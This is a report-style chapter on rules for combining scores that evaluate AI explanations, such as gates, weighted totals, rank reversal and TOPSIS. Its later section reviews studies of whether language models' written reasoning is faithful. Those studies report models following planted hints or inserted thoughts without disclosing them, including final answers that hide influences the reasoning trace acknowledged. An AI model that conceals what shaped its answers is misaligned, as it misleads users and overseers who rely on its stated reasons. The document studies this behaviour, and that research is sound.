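A hospital choosing an explanation for its admission model may have a fidelity score, comprehension test results, ratings from its nurses and the results of a decision trial. One kind of score doesn't reliably predict another, so different explanations will often score best on different measures. To pick one, or decide that none is good enough, the hospital needs a combination rule, a procedure that turns several scores into one verdict.

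### One set of scores, three winners

In an invented example, the hospital compares three explanations. A is a chart of all 23 triage readings, B is a chart of the five readings with the largest attributions, and C is a one-sentence rule. Each has scores from 0 to 1 for trustworthiness, understandability and usefulness. The last three columns show the results of three simple rules, with the winner in bold.

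| | Trustworthiness | Understandability | Usefulness | Average | Weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Worst score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.74** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | **0.65** |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.68** | 0.57 | 0.40 |

If the scores are averaged, C's clarity can make up for its doubtful truth. Judging each explanation by its worst score prevents this and protects the hospital from an explanation with a serious weakness, but it ignores the other two scores. An explanation with three scores of 0.66 would beat one with scores of 0.65, 1 and 1.

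A small change in the weights can change the winner. Suppose understandability and usefulness always have equal weight. C wins if trustworthiness has less than 37.5% of the total weight, B wins from there to about 41%, and A wins above that. Equal weights for all three give trustworthiness 33%, so a hospital that chose them by default would be close to both switching points.

### Gates

A gate is a minimum score that an explanation must reach before the evaluator considers anything else. If the hospital requires a trustworthiness score of at least 0.5 and then picks the most useful explanation that qualifies, it chooses B. With a minimum of 0.7, only A qualifies. With a minimum of 0.4, C also qualifies and is chosen as the most useful. Gates suit qualities for which high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one, but someone has to justify the minimum.

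*Evaluating Explainability*, the framework for medical images mentioned earlier, sets out the fullest gate procedure. Miguel Lago and three other scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published it in a journal in January 2026. It expresses their own views, not FDA policy. They wanted a procedure that needed as little human evaluation as possible, because user studies burden manufacturers and regulators.

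They tried it on two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model one at a time and records how the output changes. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the model's internal activity. The model's task was to detect lesions in 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. To make sure the model made some mistakes, they trained it on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 mm.

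| Gate, in order | What the method must show | How the researchers tested it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Consistency (stability) | Similar images get similar heatmaps | Changed the radiation dose and rotated the images | Heatmaps changed noticeably while the model's accuracy held steady |
| 2. Plausibility | Heatmaps match what experts consider relevant | Measured the overlap with the lesion | Ablation CAM did significantly better |
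| 3. Fidelity | Heatmaps reflect how the model works | Randomised parts of the model, and masked the highlighted area | Ablation CAM did better |
| 4. Usefulness | Clinicians do the task better or faster | Not tested | None |

Neither method passed or failed, because the framework has no preset thresholds. Lago and colleagues say that users must set and justify a threshold for each task and type of image. Different tasks can reasonably have different standards, but a gate can't reject anything without a threshold. The study shows that evaluators can calculate the scores, and that Ablation CAM scored higher than Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity. To show that the gates let the right methods through, it would also have had to test the usefulness of methods that passed and of some that failed.

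Some of the tests are also open to question. One consistency example rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is not a small change. In the paper's illustration of high fidelity, the researchers masked the area the heatmap had highlighted, and the heatmap changed a lot but the model's prediction did not. An unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap in an ordinary deletion test.

### Should plausibility come before fidelity?

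Lago and colleagues argue that an explanation that fails the plausibility test may lack meaningful insight, regardless of its connection to how the model works. But one of their own examples undercuts this argument. In it, a classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information printed in the background of the image. A true explanation of this classifier would look implausible, as did the heatmap that highlighted a hospital's name. Under their procedure, it would fail at the second gate and nobody would measure its fidelity.

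Swapping the two gates would not save it. If an explanation must pass every gate, the same explanations survive in any order, and this one would simply fail later. What the order changes is how much the evaluator learns on the way. With plausibility first, the evaluator knows only that the heatmap looks wrong, and can't tell a bad explanation from a bad model. With fidelity first, the two scores together point to the next step:

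| | High plausibility | Low plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High fidelity** | Test the explanation with users | Investigate the model |
| **Low fidelity** | Reject the explanation, which could mislead people | Reject the explanation |

The best remedy is therefore to measure fidelity first and stop requiring a minimum plausibility score. A low plausibility score for a faithful explanation is evidence about how the model works. The guidelines by Jin and colleagues come closer to this approach, because they call for testing truthfulness first and then checking whether explanations look less reasonable when the model is wrong.

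The plausibility gate rejects the heatmap but not the classifier. Lago and colleagues could reply that their framework is for clinicians, who gain nothing from an explanation of a broken classifier, but that is a good reason to keep the classifier out of the clinic. Fidelity is probably the easier test to run first, though they could argue that their order saves effort by removing poor methods early. On real mammograms, radiologists would have to mark the relevant areas before anyone could score plausibility, while software can run most fidelity tests without those marks.

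Errors also accumulate across a series of gates. If each of three computed gates wrongly rejects 10% of good methods, and the errors are independent, together they reject 27%. The actual error rate per gate may be higher than 10%, because the computed measures agree poorly with one another.

### Weighted totals

A weighted total multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

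where each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every set of weights implies a rate of exchange. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, losing 0.1 of trustworthiness costs as much as losing 0.3 of understandability. With equal weights, C beats A because its advantages in understandability (0.55) and usefulness (0.10) outweigh its disadvantage in trustworthiness (0.50).

Whether a high score for clarity should outweigh a low score for accuracy depends on the use. For a nurse who only needs a reminder to check a reading, a clear but rough explanation may be good enough. An applicant who wants to challenge a rejected loan gains nothing from a clear reason that isn't the real one. In that case a weighted total is the wrong rule, because a high enough clarity score could make up for a false explanation.

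Evaluators can, for example, ask the intended users for weights, as in the survey by Liao and colleagues, or take them from the law. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) rates each explanation method from 1 to 5 on several properties. It then calculates a "compliance score" between 0 and 1 for each article of the EU's AI Act, with weights that depend on whether the Act makes a property mandatory, partly required or optional. The weights are then based on more than the evaluator's taste, but somebody still has to decide how many times more a mandatory property should count than an optional one. Sovrano and colleagues also note that the scores are meaningful only relative to the methods they compared, so a high score doesn't establish that a method complies with the law.

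*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) avoids a single set of weights by calculating three totals for different stakeholders. It rates families of methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, based mainly on published literature. Its fixed weights produce these totals, before any adjustment for context:

| Method | Auditability (0.6) and traceability (0.4) | Comprehensibility (0.6) and actionability (0.4) | Fidelity (0.5), debugging (0.4) and efficiency (0.1) |
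| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 3.0 | **4.9** |
| LIME | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.4 | **5.0** | 3.5 |
| Extracted rules | **5.0** | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Prototypes | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Each total puts a different method first, which a single overall average would have hidden. However, the ratings are for methods in general, not for explanations of a particular model. SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for fidelity before anyone has tested it on the model in question, but the benchmarks described earlier show that a method's rank can change a lot with the type of input.

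If the right weights are unclear, the evaluator can vary them and see whether the top-scoring explanation changes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) does this with simulated data. Detailed text scores highest when the weight on trust calibration (roughly, whether people's trust matches what the system deserves) is low, and spoken analogies become more competitive as that weight rises. The choice of explanation clearly depends on the weights, even if, as the paper concludes, the trade-off between understanding and calibrated trust isn't sensitive to them.

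Equal weights aren't neutral either, because scores can overlap. Suppose the hospital adds a satisfaction rating to its three scores and weights all four equally. If satisfaction and understandability mostly reflect the same general impression, that impression's weight rises from a third to half, although nobody decided that it should. Similarly, if the hospital measured usefulness in a decision trial, that score already includes whatever understandability contributed to the nurses' decisions. A separate understandability score counts that contribution twice, unless understandability also matters for something the trial didn't measure, such as explaining the decision to the patient.

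The evaluator must also decide whether the total should use people's ratings of a quality or a direct measurement of it. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, proposed a way of merging six measures of explanations for film recommendations, and collected 147 responses to an online questionnaire. People rated "This movie is similar to movies you watched before" as the most efficient explanation, meaning the one that best helped them decide quickly, but timing showed that they decided faster with three of the other five. A total that used the ratings would therefore give this explanation more credit for efficiency than the decision times support.

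### How a poor option can change the winner

Scores often come in different units. Fidelity might be a correlation, understandability a test mark and usefulness a number of seconds saved, so evaluators rescale them before adding them up. A common formula is

rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest are taken from the options under comparison. The best option on each quality gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With equal weights, rescaling A, B and C this way leaves them in the same order as before, with C first, B second and A last.

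Now suppose a supplier offers a fourth explanation, D, with scores of 0.90 for trustworthiness and 0 for understandability and usefulness. Nobody would choose D, since A is just as trustworthy and better in both other respects. But adding it reverses the order of the other three:

| | Rescaled average without D | Rescaled average with D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | **0.76** |
| B | 0.52 | 0.72 |
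| C | **0.67** | 0.67 |
| D | Not included | 0.33 |

The explanations and the hospital's official weights haven't changed, but with D included, rescaling makes differences in usefulness and understandability count for less. Without D, usefulness ran only from 0.60 to 0.70, so rescaling stretched a difference of 0.10 to the full range, and it counted as much as a difference of 0.50 in trustworthiness. With D, usefulness runs from 0 to 0.70, and the rescaled gap between A and C shrinks from 1 to 0.14. A's low understandability also lowers its combined score much less. Its lead in trustworthiness is unchanged, so A now wins.

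Specialists in multi-criteria decision-making, which studies such rules, call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) gives an example from another popular method. Two options have priorities of 0.60 and 0.40, and adding a clearly worse third option changes them to 0.45 and 0.50. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), virtually every method in the field is prone to some type of rank reversal, and specialists still debate what it implies.

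It seems fairly clear that whether explanation A is better than C for the nurses shouldn't depend on whether a supplier also offered D. If it does, a developer could make a favoured method win by adding a useless one to the comparison.

The usual remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance. The hospital could set 0 for fidelity at the score of a random explanation, and 0 for usefulness at the nurses' performance with the AI's output alone. It could set 1 at the best result it thinks achievable. Adding D then changes nothing. The hospital still has to defend these choices, because they affect how much each quality counts. If it sets 1 for usefulness at a gain of 10 percentage points in correct decisions, each point counts twice as much as it would if 1 were set at 20. Weights therefore make sense only in relation to the scales. Asking how much trustworthiness the hospital would give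 up for five more correct decisions in every hundred is better than asking how important usefulness is, which is too vague.

### TOPSIS

TOPSIS (the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks options by their distance from a perfect option and from a terrible one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the scores on a common scale and multiply each by its weight.
2. Define an ideal option, with the best value for every quality, and an anti-ideal option, with the worst.
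3. Measure each option's straight-line distance from both.
4. Calculate its closeness, which is (distance from the anti-ideal) ÷ (distance from the ideal + distance from the anti-ideal), and rank the options from highest to lowest.

For A, B and C with equal weights, and with the ideal fixed at 1 for everything and the anti-ideal at 0, the results are:

| | Distance from ideal | Distance from anti-ideal | Closeness |
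| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.58 | 1.16 | **0.67** |
| C | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

TOPSIS ranks B first, although the weights are equal and C has the highest average. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, 2023) shows that, with equal weights, both distances depend only on the average of an option's scores and on how much the scores vary. If the average is above the midpoint of the scale, uneven scores reduce the option's closeness, as happens to C. If two explanations have the same average below the midpoint, TOPSIS ranks the more uneven one higher. An evaluator who uses TOPSIS therefore takes a position on how far strengths may offset weaknesses, probably without intending to.

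The original TOPSIS takes the ideal and anti-ideal from the options being compared, which makes it prone to rank reversal. Susmaga and colleagues avoid this by choosing a suitable minimum and maximum for each criterion. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) describes similar proposals with fixed reference points, but warns that outliers among the initial options can still distort the results.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses TOPSIS to combine explanations rather than choose the best one. For each record, LIME, SHAP and Anchor (a method that produces rules) each ranked the features by importance. Software scored the three rankings for complexity, stability and faithfulness, and TOPSIS turned those scores into a weight for each method. The researchers then merged the rankings, giving more influence to methods with higher weights. They weighted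 the three qualities equally because they saw no consensus on any other weighting.

The merged explanation was tested on five datasets, three about credit and two about health, with five or ten records from each. The main aim was for it never to come last on any measure. It mostly succeeded, but on one credit dataset it tied with Anchor for the worst average rank on faithfulness. SHAP had the best average rank on stability in every dataset but did poorly on complexity. Averaging each explanation's ranks across the three measures puts SHAP alone ahead of the merged explanation on two datasets, tied with it on one and narrowly behind on two. None of these differences means much with so few records.

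The tests also favoured the merged explanation, because they used the same three measures that had determined what went into it. No users took part. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed, while Anchor looks for conditions that are enough to keep the output the same. A merged ranking measures neither of these exactly, so it isn't clear what it shows about the model.

### Giving experienced users more weight

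When users rate explanations, the evaluator also has to combine the users. Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give more weight to people with more experience. Their Degree of Trust-Satisfaction uses two questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5. For each person,

trust score T = average of (trust with the explanation − trust before it + 4) ÷ 8

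satisfaction score S = average of (satisfaction rating − 1) ÷ 4

Both run from 0 to 1, and a T of 0.5 means that the explanation didn't change the person's trust in the model. The overall score is

sum of e × [i × T + (1 − i) × S] ÷ sum of e

where e is the weight for the person's expertise and i is the importance of trust relative to satisfaction. In the study, e was 0.25 for people with less than three years' experience and rose in steps to 1 for those with more than ten.

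Reis and colleagues show how much the experience weight e can change the score. Suppose two people give an explanation full marks and a third gives it zero. If the third person is experienced (e = 1) and the other two are not (e = 0.25), the score is 0.33. If the first two are experienced and the third is not, the same ratings give a score of 0.89.

Reis and colleagues tried the score at a Bosch car electronics business in Portugal, where a model forecasts demand for components. Five Bosch employees, mostly data scientists, and five academic researchers rated eight kinds of chart. Among the employees, the SHAP waterfall plot, which shows how each feature moved a single prediction up or down, scored highest. It was also one of the charts they disagreed about most, and Reis and colleagues attribute its lead to a more experienced employee who liked it. That person had four to six years' experience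 and the others had up to three, so under the study's weights that person's ratings counted for a third of the total. Another chart scored only slightly lower and had the highest agreement. Reis and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting agreement along with the score.

Weighting ratings by experience makes sense when people judge facts, such as whether a forecast fits what usually happens to orders. It is harder to justify when they rate satisfaction. A senior planner knows no better than a trainee whether the trainee finds a chart clear, and if trainees will use the chart most, their ratings should count most.

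The score also treats every rise in trust as an improvement, even if the model doesn't deserve it. One of the trust statements is "I am wary of the ML model", and the published algorithm has no step that reverses the answers. Unless the researchers reversed them beforehand, an explanation's score rose if it made people more wary on that item or less wary on the others. The score doesn't measure fidelity either, but that mattered less here than it might elsewhere, because four of the eight charts plotted SHAP values in different ways, so the study was partly a comparison of chart designs.

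### Profiles

A profile reports the scores side by side and leaves the reader to weigh them. *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting explanations written by AI, shows why this can be better than a total. One explanation scored 1.000 for concept attribution, 0.479 for contrastiveness and 0.333 for visual fidelity. Its average is 0.60, but it would need quite different repairs from an explanation with three scores near 0.60. When people testing the tool could see how it had calculated each score, some also began to question the scores. In one case, a low contrastiveness score was hard to interpret because the calculation had hidden the words it needed.

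A scorecard is a profile in a standard format. Lago and colleagues propose one with two parts. The descriptive part covers the explanation method and software, the intended users and task, known failures and the design of any user study. The quantitative part reports the results for their four criteria. A reader who disagrees with the order of the gates can still use the card, as long as the evaluator fills in all the scores instead of stopping at the first failure.

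Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, leave out numbers almost entirely. Their sheet, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, consists mostly of boxes to tick:

| Part of the sheet | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Background | Whether the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts are available |
| Veracity | Whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what the developers did to ensure it |
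| Global explanations | Whether users can find out how the system works, and how well |
| Local explanations | Whether they are interactive, can suit different people, and state their confidence and scope |
| Questions answered | "Why?", "Why not?", "What if?" and others, including what would have to change to get a different result |
| Automation | Whether the system produces explanations itself or people must assemble them |

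One suggested test of veracity is to look for two situations in which the system behaves differently but the explanation mentions only things the situations have in common. Such an explanation can't give the whole reason for the behaviour.

They filled in the sheet for six systems. ChatGPT, used for travel recommendations, could answer many kinds of question, but there was no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. A coffee-serving robot's explanations were reliable because they came directly from its planning software, but developers had to assemble them by hand. A total might have rated the two about equally, whereas the sheet shows a buyer how their weaknesses differ.

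The sheet has no place for test results, so it records what a system offers but not whether people benefit. For example, a tick beside "Why not?" means users can ask the question, but they may not understand the answer. Only the sheet's inventors have used it so far, and nobody knows whether two evaluators would fill it in the same way.

A profile also leaves the verdict to someone who must eventually choose between ChatGPT and a less talkative system with reliable explanations, and who will weigh the scores in a way nobody else can inspect. Winikoff and colleagues partly address this by asking evaluators to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk before they start. A hospital could go further by writing down, before it sees any results, which weaknesses would rule a system out.

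### Dependencies between qualities

Gates, totals and profiles all treat the qualities as separate items. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (May 2026), by computer scientists and philosophers, argues that it is a mistake to list all the qualities as equals, because trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as fidelity and stability.

The proposal has three steps. Experts start with the goal, such as legal compliance, and draw a diagram with an arrow from one quality to another when nobody can meaningfully pursue the second until the first is in place. Next, they check how feasible each quality is by asking whether it has a clear definition, a formal version, a working method and a way to measure it. Finally, they turn the gaps into research tasks. The paper works through two cases, one about people who oversee an AI system as it runs and one about auditors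 who decide whether a system may go on the market.

The paper is mainly about planning research, but its idea also works as a rule for combining scores, in which a score counts only if the qualities it depends on are good enough. For an auditor, a clear explanation is useful only if it is true, so C's 0.95 for understandability does not count while its trustworthiness is 0.40. This rule resembles a gate, but its order depends on what each score would mean without the others, while Lago and colleagues order their gates largely to save effort. The rule does not support putting a plausibility gate before fidelity, because an explanation can be true without looking sensible.

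It is hard to tell which dependencies are real. A nurse's decisions can improve with a false explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed, so usefulness doesn't always require fidelity. In the oversight case, the paper treats the AI system's robustness as dependent on the robustness of its explanations. That makes sense for someone who relies on explanations to *check* whether the system is robust, but a system can be robust without any explanations.

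*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges that its diagrams rest on the judgement of the people who drew them, that other experts could draw different ones, and that no large-scale study has tested them. A simple test would be to deliberately lower one quality and see whether the quality that supposedly depends on it also falls. When Baer and colleagues did something like this by making heatmaps less correct, people's predictions got worse. That supports a link from fidelity to understanding the model, at least for their task.

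### Uncertainty in the scores

Each score is an estimate, but all these rules treat the scores as exact. Suppose every score for A, B and C has a standard error of 0.05, which is realistic for a small user study. C's average is 0.017 higher than B's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.04. If B and C were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about two times in three. The hospital should therefore treat B and C as tied on their averages and choose between them for some other reason.

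Ratings by experts can be even less reliable. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), seven experts rated explanations of automatic control systems, such as one that regulates a greenhouse. The averages, out of 5, were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. On the cases the experts had in common, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust. A total calculated from those averages to two decimal places would look far more precise than it was.

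Collecting more data reduces this kind of error, but not the uncertainty about whether a score measures the right thing. The toy model from Shanklin and colleagues showed that different fidelity measures can favour different explanations, so whoever fills in the trustworthiness column has chosen a fidelity measure before any weights are applied. If A scored 0.55 instead of 0.90 on another fidelity measure, and the scores for B and C stayed the same, A's total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would fall from 0.74 to 0.53, moving it from first place to last.

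An evaluator can account for both kinds of uncertainty by recalculating the verdict many times, varying the scores within their margins of error and trying each reasonable fidelity measure and a range of defensible weights. If A wins in 95% of the runs, the hospital can choose it with some confidence. If A, B and C each win about a third of the runs, the scores don't show which is best. Deciding what the explanation is for, or running a larger trial, would then help more than looking for a more sophisticated formula.

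## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write reasons for its own answers, whereas a SHAP chart is calculated by software from a model's behaviour. If a hospital asked a language model about the 79-year-old patient, it might write that low oxygen and breathlessness make admission likely. Such explanations are nearly always readable and often persuasive, so they do well in tests of understandability. Those results are little evidence of fidelity, because the stated reasons are themselves output of the model and may not reflect how it reached its answer.

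### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer, so the reasons it gives can't have caused the answer. The model may produce whatever reasons usually accompany an answer of that kind. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can shape it, because language models generate text piece by piece and everything written so far becomes part of the input for the next piece. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

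A chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer, can leave out something that mattered or include steps that had no effect. It is therefore not necessarily better evidence than a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared the two by having other language models read them and predict the first model's answers to related questions. Chains of thought improved the stronger reader's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, and post-hoc explanations improved it by 15.6. The weaker reader's gains were 30.2 and 31.5 points.

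### Planting a hint

The most common fidelity test for written reasons has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

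In 2023, Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* introduced a test of whether a model's explanation mentions a bias that influenced its answer. They biased the prompts by, for example, suggesting an answer or arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, while the explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the bias. When Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

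*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure whether they disclosed the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and three other models voted on the cases where it found none.

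| Hint | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrase search and vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
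| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a phrase search counts any mention. It would pass reasoning in which the model mentions the professor's view, claims to work out the problem independently and then gives the professor's answer. The top-ranked model also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the phrase search, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

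DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what instructions the judge was given.

The results also depend on whether the evaluator reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer may omit the hint only because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only that answer doesn't learn about the hint.

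Medical questions produce similar failures. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed wrong hints in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the wrong hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

An influence may reach the model through a document instead of the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in emails or notes returned by a software tool. The researchers looked for reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer, a stricter test than looking for a mention of the clue. Such statements were less common in all 15 models when the clue came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage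 points. They were also less common when the models had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Answers matched the clue only 43% to 58% of the time, so some matches were probably coincidences, where the reasoning did not need to mention the clue. If clues from tools influenced answers less, coincidences could explain part of the gap. The result is still a concern for hospitals, where a model would get most of its information from records.

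*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) found that 11 models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but, when asked, said they had noticed them. However, a model may notice a hint without using it, and a leading question may make it more likely to say yes.

The hint test has other weaknesses. A model may switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there was nothing to disclose. Newer models also follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Success on hint tests may not carry over to other influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

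### Altering the written reasoning

A second kind of test changes the model's reasoning but not the question. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. They found that the effect of such changes varied greatly between tasks. Suppose a model reasons that an oxygen saturation of 89% is dangerously low and concludes that the patient needs admission. The tester changes the sentence to call the reading normal, then lets the model continue. If the conclusion stays the same, the original sentence probably wasn't needed to reach it.

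If editing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model used that reasoning, but the text may still be incomplete. A hint it never mentions could have influenced the answer more. If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake planted in it. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, just as replacing pixels in a deletion test can produce an image unlike real ones.

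*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answers and whether the model discloses that effect. The researchers inserted thoughts into the model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

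Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial edits by measuring what each step contributes as the model wrote it. They stop the reasoning just before a step, let the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same from just after the step:

contribution of a step = share reaching the same answer after it − share reaching the same answer before it

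In one geometry problem, a model wrote two sentences in which it stopped to check for an error. They looked about equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps that made a clear difference of more than 10 percentage points were rare. Other language models that tried to identify these steps by reading the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model to identify them helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

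Du and colleagues also found that when a small model was allowed to think at length, the share of its responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Their conclusion that these problems were effectively solved before the response began goes too far, because the repeated runs included all the reasoning still to come. A high score at the start shows that the model could reach the answer by many routes, but it may still have needed one of them. The experiments also used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems.

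*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that critics expect too much when they want a chain of thought to record every influence. It instead treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use for tasks they can't do in one go. This is a good reason to expect chains of thought to be more informative on hard problems than on multiple-choice questions with the answer attached. It is less reassuring for an applicant who wants to know why a lender's model rejected them, since the model may need little reasoning to make that decision.

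### Predicting the model's other answers

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps readers predict the model's answers to related questions. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and testing it is a form of the counterfactual simulation described earlier. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

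*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures of a model's explanations. Precision is how often the answers people infer from an explanation match the model's actual answers, and generality is how widely the explanation applies to other inputs. An explanation that only restates the case may be precise but has little generality.

Precision alone doesn't show what the explanation added, because readers can often guess the answer anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore use

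normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair were usually real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations improved the readers' accuracy, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

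This is the best evidence that written reasons contain real information about a model. But explanations by a different model that had given the same answer worked almost as well. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Across the five model families, a substitute explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers may therefore have learned mostly how language models generally approach such cases, and only a little from information a model has about itself that other models lack.

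Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men again, which contradicts that principle.

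People may benefit much less from these explanations than models do. In the human part of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Models gained much more, although the comparison isn't exact because their gains were measured over more explanations. Even so, evaluators shouldn't assume that an explanation that helps a model will also help a person.

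Karvonen and colleagues extended the idea to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software looks for surprising responses, edits the prompt to find out what causes them, and runs the model 30 times on each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short piece of code that generates random numbers, and it got their range wrong in 26 of 30 runs. After the software renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs, so the names had caused it. An explanation that blamed the arithmetic would have sounded reasonable but failed this test.

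Researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model propose the edit itself. A claim that a different wording would have changed the answer is easier to check than a vague reason, because the evaluator can run that wording.

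### Language models as judges

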